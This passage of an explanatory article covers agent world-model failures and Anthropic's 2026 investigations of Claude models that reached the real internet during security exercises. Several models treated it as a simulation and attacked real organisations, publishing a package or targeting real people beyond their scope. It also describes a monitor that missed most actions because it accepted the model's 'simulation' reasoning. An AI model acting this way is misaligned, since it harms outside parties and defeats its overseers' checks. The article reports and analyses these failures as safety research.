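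With DeepSeek-V4-Flash, the best existing method answered 20.5 per cent of the questions correctly, and the team's own method, StateMem, answered 36.3 per cent. StateMem stores facts as separate entries, marks an entry as superseded when a newer one replaces it, and flags for rechecking everything that depended on the old value. The SRI team had proposed similar links between facts for Shakey. When Fan and colleagues added a simple version of StateMem to six other systems, scores rose by 32 to 67 percentage points. After a comparison with added text of similar length and cost, they attributed 15 to 32 of those points to how the facts were organised.

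The low scores do not show how often agents lose track in ordinary work, because the conversations are designed to mislead them. The team also tested its own method on its own benchmark. But the comparison with added text is good evidence that models benefit when a program tracks which facts are current, even if all the facts are already in the conversation.

More reasoning did not clearly help. On 50 LongMemEval questions, DeepSeek-V4-Flash scored 84 per cent without a written chain of reasoning and 76 per cent with one, a difference small enough to be due to chance.

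### Valid actions from a wrong state

An agent can lose track of its surroundings while all its commands still work. In *World-Model Collapse as a Phase Transition*, Song and Cai (2026) tested language-model agents on artificial tasks in which the true state is known at every step. They varied the number of facts to track, the number of available actions, the length of the task, how much the facts depended on one another, what the agent could observe and how often the state changed.

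The agents consistently succeeded on easy settings and failed on hard ones. In a narrow range between the two, one more step or a slightly larger state could make performance collapse suddenly. The step-by-step records showed that the agents lost track of the true state before their actions became invalid. Stronger models also collapsed, but at harder settings.

Software normally reports only invalid actions, so an agent may get no error message until it tries something impossible, and by then several valid commands may have done damage. If Gupta's explanation is right, all of his agent's moves were valid, and every one after the first destroyed a file. Similarly, a legal next turn from the transformers trained on taxi routes was poor evidence that the model had the right location.

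The sudden collapse may partly reflect how success is measured. If a task requires 20 facts and fails when any one is wrong, an agent that gets each fact right 99 per cent of the time, independently of the others, will succeed 82 per cent of the time. At 95 per cent accuracy it will succeed 36 per cent of the time, and at 90 per cent only 12. A modest loss of accuracy on each fact can thus look like a collapse in the results. The effect on people who rely on the agent is the same either way, but if this is the explanation, small improvements in tracking could also bring large gains.

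### Choosing what to check

The obvious remedy is to look at the world before acting on a belief about it, but an agent that checked everything would get little else done. EnvProbe, the method that Song and Cai propose in *Ask the World Before Acting*, gives each belief a score:

score = importance to the task + relevance to the next action + time since the last check + the agent's own doubt

Each term is between 0 and 1. The time term rises by 0.1 per step and stops at 1. If the highest score passes a threshold, the agent checks that belief, corrects it if necessary and plans again. Applied to Gupta's folder, with invented values, the calculation might look like this:

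| Belief | Importance | Relevance | Time | Doubt | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The new folder exists | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0.2 | 0.05 | 2.25 |
| The README file has not changed | 0.2 | 0 | 0.8 | 0.3 | 1.3 |

With a threshold of 2, the agent would look for the folder before moving anything into it, even though it has almost no doubt that the folder exists. An agent that checked only what it was unsure about would reread the README file instead. The first two terms are worth including because agents are often confident when they make silent errors.

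Song and Cai tested the method in three simulated environments, involving objects and locks, software tools that depend on one another, and routes that open and close. They report that it substantially increased the share of beliefs that were correct at the end of a task. But every check used up one step. If an agent has 20 steps for a task that needs 15 actions, it can make five checks, and a sixth would leave the task unfinished even if the agent's world model were accurate. Song and Cai therefore measure accuracy and task success separately. In one variant, a second model reviews the choice of what to check, which also adds calls to that model.

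All the tests used GPT-4o mini, a small model that was already old in 2026, and every check returned the true value. A real check can be incomplete, or the agent can misread it, so the benefit for current agents on real computers is uncertain. This paper, the study of collapse and the work on StateMemBench are all preprints, released before peer review.

An agent that can check its assumptions may still not do so. Kumar and colleagues cite an experiment in which agents had a perfect simulator of their surroundings but often failed to consult it when it would have helped, or misused its results.

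### Errors that agents repair

Despite these failures, agents can complete long tasks. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, estimates the length of task, measured in a skilled person's working time, that a model can complete half the time. By 2026 its estimates for the best models had reached many hours. Suppose such a task takes 500 commands. If any error made the whole task fail, an agent could make no more than about one error in 720 commands and still succeed half the time. Agents probably make errors more often than that and repair many of them.

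In the front-page Hacker News discussion, a programmer described how Claude deleted a program's main source file while removing an unused function. Claude noticed the mistake at once and restored the file with a version-control command that returns files to an earlier saved state. According to the programmer, this was the wrong command for the purpose, but it worked because he had told Claude to save a version after every command. The repair therefore depended on his precaution as well as on Claude noticing the error. Many other errors may go unrepaired, since METR's figures show that half of the attempts at tasks of that length fail.

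### Checking the result instead of the report

WinBuzzer's account of Gupta's analysis attributes the loss to the lack of a "read-after-write" check, which means reading back what one has just written. After running `mkdir`, the agent would list the desktop's contents to check that the new folder is there. The listing comes from the disk, so it can show that the folder is missing even if the agent believes it exists. If the agent instead rereads its context to judge whether the command worked, it relies on the same text that led to that belief.

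One reader suggested having a second language model challenge the first one's output. The second model may catch reasoning errors, but if it reads only the first one's log, it has no new information about the disk. The autopilot on the Royal Majesty had the same weakness when it checked the ship's position against a receiver that used the same compass and speed log.

Gemini CLI's documentation describes a different safeguard, in which the user sees the proposed changes before the agent edits a file and can accept or reject them. This protects against unwanted edits, but it shows only what the agent intends to do, not what happens afterwards. Gupta could reasonably have approved the move, because he had asked for it. The documentation also advises users to reread the file after an edit or, better, to run the project's tests.

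The most important check comes just before a step that the agent cannot undo, because discovering after the third move that two files are missing will not bring them back. The agent should also check after the moves, since confirming that the folder exists after `mkdir` does not prove that all three files reached it. It should count the files there and perhaps compare their sizes with those of the originals.

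Even then, somebody could delete the folder between the check and the move. The backslash at the end of the destination guards against that too, without adding a step, because it makes the move fail if the folder is missing. Backups protect against errors that nobody foresaw, as long as the agent can't reach the backups. Restricting the agent to its working folder would not have protected Gupta's files, because they were inside it. An agent with free use of that folder can also delete the version history stored there.

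## Claude models that took the real internet for a simulation

An agent can also receive evidence that its world model is wrong, and write down the right conclusion, without changing what it does. In 2026 Anthropic found that four of its Claude language models had intruded on real organisations during security exercises. Anthropic had told the models that they had no internet access, but a set-up mistake had given them access. Two of the four concluded that the internet they had reached was a simulation.

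Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) appeared on 30 July, after the company searched 141,006 test runs. In each exercise, the model had to find a secret, called the flag, on a machine in a fictional network. Irregular, an outside company, provided the environment, and a misunderstanding between the two companies left the machines with live internet access. Anthropic's instructions also set no limits on where the models could look for the flag. Neither of the two organisations that Anthropic had reached by publication had noticed the intrusion.

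Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), which followed on 9 September, adds a fourth incident from January and examines the first three in depth. A wider search of about 481 million transcripts found no other incidents as serious. The runs lasted between about 10 and 34 hours of active work, so the models had plenty of time to work out whether they were in a simulation.

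### What each model took the internet for

Claude Opus 4.7 had to find the name of a user of a fictional company's chat application. In the run that Anthropic studied most closely, it attacked the intended target for about 1,800 actions without success, then searched more widely and found a real company with almost the same name. In its reasoning, the text that a model writes before each action, it called the site and its users real. It assumed that the site was in scope because the name matched and the exercise network could reach it. The model mistook the same company for its target in all four runs of that exercise.

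An unnamed internal research model at Anthropic lost its assigned target when the machine shut down automatically after 24 hours. Its search for the target led it onto the internet. Unlike Gupta's agent, which never looked for the missing folder, this model did check. It used about 50,000 tokens to test whether the internet was real. It found a genuine digital certificate, which a website uses to prove its identity. It also found that a well-known public file store was missing and that some replies came back faster than it thought a real connection allowed. It concluded that it was inside a sealed replica of the internet. About 600 actions later, it recognised a real company's name, declared the company out of scope and stopped.

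Claude Mythos 5 noticed signs of the real internet within its first 100 actions. It wrote that the sign-up page of PyPI, the public registry of Python software, "smells like the REAL internet". In its next piece of reasoning, it noted that uploading a harmful package there would be a real attack and not okay, then decided that the internet was probably simulated. Its reasons included that it did not recognise the organisations that had issued the certificates, which were genuine, and that the systems gave the year as 2026.

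Unfamiliar names and dates later than a model's training text are not good evidence of a simulation. The training text ends some time before anyone uses the model, so the model should expect to find both in the real world. In one of Anthropic's later stress tests, a model assumed that the real year was 2025 and treated 2026 as a sign that the scenario was staged.

Mythos 5 then published the package, and 15 outside systems installed it. Anthropic believes all 15 belonged to security companies that routinely test new packages. The model took them for scripted actors in the exercise. Unlike Hakuto-R's software, which rejected correct altimeter readings, Mythos 5 accepted what it saw but reinterpreted it to fit its belief that it was in a simulation.

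In the January incident, an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 accidentally made its target unreachable. It tried to abandon the task, but a fault in Anthropic's software kept the command from working, and the model tried seven more times. It assumed that the machines it found belonged to the exercise, though it never called its surroundings a simulation. In only 1 per cent of its reasoning steps did it consider that the machines might belong to somebody else.

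### Why a replica is hard to rule out

A model told that it has no internet access has good reason to doubt that it is on the internet. As Anthropic pointed out in July, security exercises often include realistic details, so a target's realism is not clear evidence that it is real. But that doubt should weaken as contrary evidence accumulates.

Suppose a model initially assigns a 1 per cent probability to the internet being real, which is odds of 1 to 99. If each sign it sees is independent of the others and twice as likely on the real internet as in a simulation, each sign doubles the odds. After seven signs the odds are 128 to 99, or 56 per cent, and after ten they are 1,024 to 99, or 91 per cent.

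If the model instead assumes that the simulation is a perfect replica, every sign is equally likely in the simulation and on the real internet, so the odds stay at 1 to 99 no matter how much the model sees. In the terms used for the Royal Majesty, the difference between the two worlds is unobservable. A model that assumes a perfect replica can therefore hold a false belief that no evidence will correct.

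The internal model applied this idea inconsistently. If a genuine certificate is not evidence of the real internet because a perfect replica would include one, then a missing file store should count against the replica being perfect. The model instead treated the oddities as evidence of a simulation and discounted much of the evidence that the internet was real.

An agent that cannot tell by looking whether the internet is real can still consider how likely it is that somebody would build a copy of the whole internet for one exercise. It can also compare the harm of being wrong in each direction. Stopping in a simulation loses the agent a flag, while continuing on the real internet harms other people's systems.

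These models may have found it hard to stop because they had a task and no accepted way to give it up. When Anthropic replayed the internal model's run with an instruction that it could end an impossible task without penalty, the model quit within four turns of finding its target gone in every replay. In replays that began after it had started debating whether the internet was real, it quit within ten turns only 40 per cent of the time.

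### The same evidence, one piece at a time

Researchers tested whether Mythos 5 could recognise the real internet by showing each tool output from the run to a separate copy of the model, without the preceding text. These copies judged 79 per cent of the outputs to be signs of a real system. During the run, Mythos 5 had clearly labelled the evidence as real in only three cases, about 1 per cent. It had described 72 per cent as part of the simulation and had not addressed the question for the rest.

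The comparison is imperfect because the researchers asked the copies a direct question but counted only what Mythos 5 wrote unprompted during the run. The copies had also not read that there was no internet access. Some of the gap may therefore reflect a sensible use of context, but it seems far too large for that to explain all of it. The gap was smaller for the internal model, whose copies judged 66 per cent of the evidence from its period of testing to be real, compared with 31 per cent in the run.

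The researchers also paused the record of Mythos 5's run at many points and asked the model whether its actions might affect real systems. At about action 70, shortly after it committed to publishing the package, it answered that they might about 88 per cent of the time. That share fell to about 15 per cent by action 250 and was near zero when the model published the package, at about action 1,400.

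Twice during the run, the software replaced the long record in the model's context with a summary. After the first summary, at about action 870, admissions fell to nearly zero. After the second, at about action 1,690, they jumped to about 40 per cent and then settled at around 30. The model was on the real internet throughout, so the change presumably came from what the summary kept and left out.

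In another experiment, the researchers replayed the run from action 67, just before Mythos 5 committed to the plan, and added details such as certificate information that made the internet look more real. The share of replays in which the model wrote that its target might be real rose from about 11 to 88 per cent, but the share in which it acted outside the exercise stayed at about 45 per cent. In replays from action 58, the latter share was between roughly 74 and 89 per cent with and without the added evidence, which again had no clear effect.

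Mythos 5 stopped following the plan only when the researchers added a line explicitly stating that the machine at the other end was live on the public internet, not a replica. With that line added, it never uploaded the package by its original route, although in 22 per cent of replays it looked for a simulated way to upload it.

A reminder of the rules also worked if it was recent. The model stopped 90 per cent of the time when the last thing in its context was a message saying that only the named systems were in scope, but 40 per cent of the time when three of its own turns had followed that message. Anthropic suspects a momentum effect, in which the model's recent activity outweighs an instruction it has already read.

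All the Mythos 5 results above start from one recorded run. Anthropic also warns that models do not write down everything that influences them and that rewording a question changed the answers. The replays began partway through that run, so the model may have kept misbehaving partly because the earlier text showed it misbehaving. Language models graded most of the results, and people could not check every grade.

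For these reasons, the comparisons between conditions are more reliable than the absolute rates. For example, admissions of real-world effects peaked at about 88 per cent near action 70 in the paused record, but a follow-up question after replays from actions 58 and 67 drew them only 10 per cent of the time when the researchers had added no evidence.

### When statements, answers and actions disagree

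Researchers can look for a language model's beliefs in what it writes, how it answers questions and what it does. The findings below draw on this evidence for the three models that Anthropic studied closely.

| Model | What it wrote during the run | What it answered when asked | What reliably changed its actions in replays |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.7 | The site is real and belongs to the exercise. | The company is real (89%) and I have permission (75%). | Signs that it had no permission |
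| Internal model | The internet is a sealed replica. | The targets are not real, except at a few points. | A statement in its own reasoning that the target was real |
| Mythos 5 | The internet is simulated. | Real effects are possible (from nearly 0 to about 88%). | An unambiguous statement that the machine was live, or a very recent reminder of the rules |

The three sources are largely consistent for Opus 4.7. It acted against the real site in 69 per cent of replays, and in about 67 per cent with a registration record showing that the company had existed for years. The rate fell to 23 per cent with a notice that access was not permitted, and nearly all of those cases involved only reading pages or data. It fell to zero with an explicit prohibition from the operator. It therefore makes sense to say that Opus 4.7 believed it had permission, since its actions depended on that belief.

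The model had little basis for this belief. When the researchers asked who had granted the permission, it admitted every time that it had none. Asked to assign probabilities to three explanations of the site, it gave an average of 25 per cent to the site belonging to a real company unconnected to the exercise. Kumar and colleagues' driver needed only a 30 per cent chance of a car in the blind spot to justify checking. Opus 4.7 raised the question of ownership or permission in only 1.5 per cent of replays.

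The sources disagree about Mythos 5, and there are several ways to read the disagreement. The model may have thought all along that a real internet was possible but unlikely. Writing that a target "may be real" is compatible with giving it a 5 per cent chance, the figure Mythos 5 gave when the researchers asked for one at action 81. When they then asked why it was proceeding if there was any such chance, it replied that 5 had been "a lazy hedge" and lowered the figure to 1 or 2 per cent. The question had made the higher figure inconvenient, but the model had received no new evidence about the internet between the two answers.

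On a less charitable reading, the model had registered that the internet was real and was making excuses. It admitted possible harm in 27 per cent of its answers when it was promised that no operator would read them, compared with 13 per cent otherwise. Anthropic also used a tool that turns a model's activations into a written description. For 44 of the 234 actions in which Mythos 5 referred to a simulation, the descriptions suggested that the environment was real. But the descriptions can contain fabricated details, and Anthropic treats these results as weak. It found no evidence that the model was explicitly aware of being dishonest.

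Another possibility is that Mythos 5 had no single belief about whether the internet was a simulation. Kaelbling and colleagues' robot bases every decision on one estimate of the state. A language model generates each answer and action afresh from its context, so its answers and actions need not rest on the same estimate. The jumps after the summaries, the private answers and the fading reminders all fit this explanation. It also assumes the least of the three, since it doesn't require the model to have been consistently mistaken or to have hidden that it knew the truth.

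Researchers can ask how much evidence it takes to change an agent's action, even without a settled account of belief. Mythos 5 seems to have needed near certainty that a target was real before it would stop, while a careful agent would have stopped unless it was nearly certain that the target was not real. The difference is in the risks an agent will accept, and a slight correction to its world model would not remove it.

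### A faulty set-up or faulty reasoning

In July, Anthropic described the incidents as "closer to a harness and operational failure than a model alignment failure". The harness is the software that surrounds a model during a test. On this reading, the models held a false but arguably reasonable belief because their instructions were false. Forkast, a trade news site, accepted that the infrastructure had failed but argued that the behaviour Anthropic had disclosed was harder to explain. Anthropic also acknowledged in July that Opus 4.7 had carried on after recognising that a system was real.

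Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) announced on 31 August that a deeper analysis was under way. In September, Anthropic reported two faults in the models themselves. One was biased reasoning, or interpreting evidence in whatever way justifies carrying on. The other was recklessness, a willingness to continue a task even when this could cause harm. The company acknowledged that it should not have made such strong claims about Claude's beliefs based on what Claude said.

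The September experiments also weakened an encouraging part of the first account. In July, Anthropic had noted that its newest model, the internal one, stopped by itself when it recognised a real company. In replays from that moment, it stopped within ten actions only 5.5 per cent of the time. If every further ten actions carried an independent 5.5 per cent chance of stopping, the model would stop within 100 actions about 43 per cent of the time. If it kept repeating the same reasoning, it might never stop. Anthropic does not know which is closer to the truth.

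The faulty set-up is still part of the explanation, since the models could not have reached these organisations without a connection. But a separate incident shows that Mythos 5 could draw similar conclusions without that fault. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) had deliberately enabled internet access for its own security tests. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that Mythos 5 went beyond the intended scope in 9 of 43 runs. In the worst case, according to AISI (2026), the model tried to get malicious code into a software project run by people outside the test. It did not cause harm.

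*Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) studied simulated versions of that test. Mythos 5 frequently reasoned that the people it was targeting were simulated, and gave invalid justifications for this. It also frequently attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that an attack would harm real people. The researchers found similar results in models from other companies, though the problem was particularly prominent in Mythos 5.

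The Indian Express' *UK's AI safety institute finds Mythos 5 kept targeting real people* adds that the researchers edited the summary of earlier events to make clear that the target was a real person with no part in the test, but this did not reduce the rate of attacks. In Anthropic's replays, an unambiguous statement did stop the original plan. The statement's position may explain the difference. Anthropic put it in the latest tool output, and its reminders about scope lost much of their effect within a few turns. The two sets of tests also involved different tasks.

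The Indian Express also reports that, in justifying its actions, Mythos 5 never made the opposite mistake of treating simulated people as real. A model that was merely confused should sometimes make that mistake. Together with Anthropic's experiments, this makes the September reading a much more convincing account of Mythos 5 than the July one. The July reading fits the early Opus 4.6 better, because that model tried repeatedly to stop and could not.

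### Where the bias may have come from

Anthropic found no single cause in the models' training. Many of the environments in which Claude models practise are simulated, with mock websites and applications, so a model may learn to assume a simulation whenever it is unsure. In about 0.025 per cent of its training episodes, Mythos 5 excused reckless or dishonest acts by saying, correctly, that its surroundings were simulated. This became less common as training went on, which is evidence against training having consistently rewarded it.

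Anthropic identified one mistake, which was leaving some exercises out of Mythos 5's final training. These exercises reward a model for accepting that a task is impossible. The company had worried that they made the model lazy, and its employees found the version without them more usable. In later simulated tests, Mythos 5 averaged about 4.1 on a scale of biased reasoning from 1 to 10, where lower is better, while a version trained on a wider range of such exercises averaged about 2.8.

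Newer models did better in a simulated exercise that had no solution within its permitted scope. Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in 82 per cent of 150 runs, compared with 31 per cent for Claude Opus 5 and 33 per cent for Claude Mythos 5.1. The program running the exercise tried to provoke bad behaviour, so these rates are probably higher than in ordinary use.

The test also does not show whether the newer models would mistake the real internet for a simulation. Whenever they did harm, they had written that their surroundings were simulated, and this time they were correct. Järviniemi and colleagues still recommend counting harmful acts in such tests as important evidence of a fault. That seems right, since a model that attacks whenever it concludes that nothing is real will attack real systems if it reaches that conclusion by mistake.

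### A monitor that accepted the excuse

Mythos 5's reasoning misled both the model itself and an Anthropic monitoring system, in which a language model reads records of other models' work and flags dangerous actions. When researchers gave the system the Mythos 5 record, it flagged only about 1 per cent of the actions, because the repeated references to a simulation led it to treat the activity as permitted. When they removed the reasoning and left the instructions, commands and results, it flagged about 50 per cent.

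The monitor had come to depend on the belief it was supposed to check. But removing the reasoning from what the monitor sees is not a general solution, because the same monitor detected the internal model's intrusion mainly from what that model had written about the harm it had caused. With only the commands and results, the monitor would probably have missed the intrusion.

Anthropic made most of these findings about its own products, but it published the Mythos 5 transcript so that others could check the analysis. It also engaged METR, which produced the estimates of task length, to investigate independently. The Straits Times' *Anthropic reports fourth cybersecurity incident with early version of Claude* states that the investigation has an initial term of eight weeks, which Anthropic and METR can extend. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause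 investigations*, METR thinks such an investigation should establish how an agent's reasoning evolved and whether the agent would have gone further in other circumstances.

METR had apparently not reported on the incidents by early November 2026. NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* mentions two METR reports from that week, one of them about the pace of Anthropic's research. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* describes that report as separate from METR's investigation into the hacking incidents.
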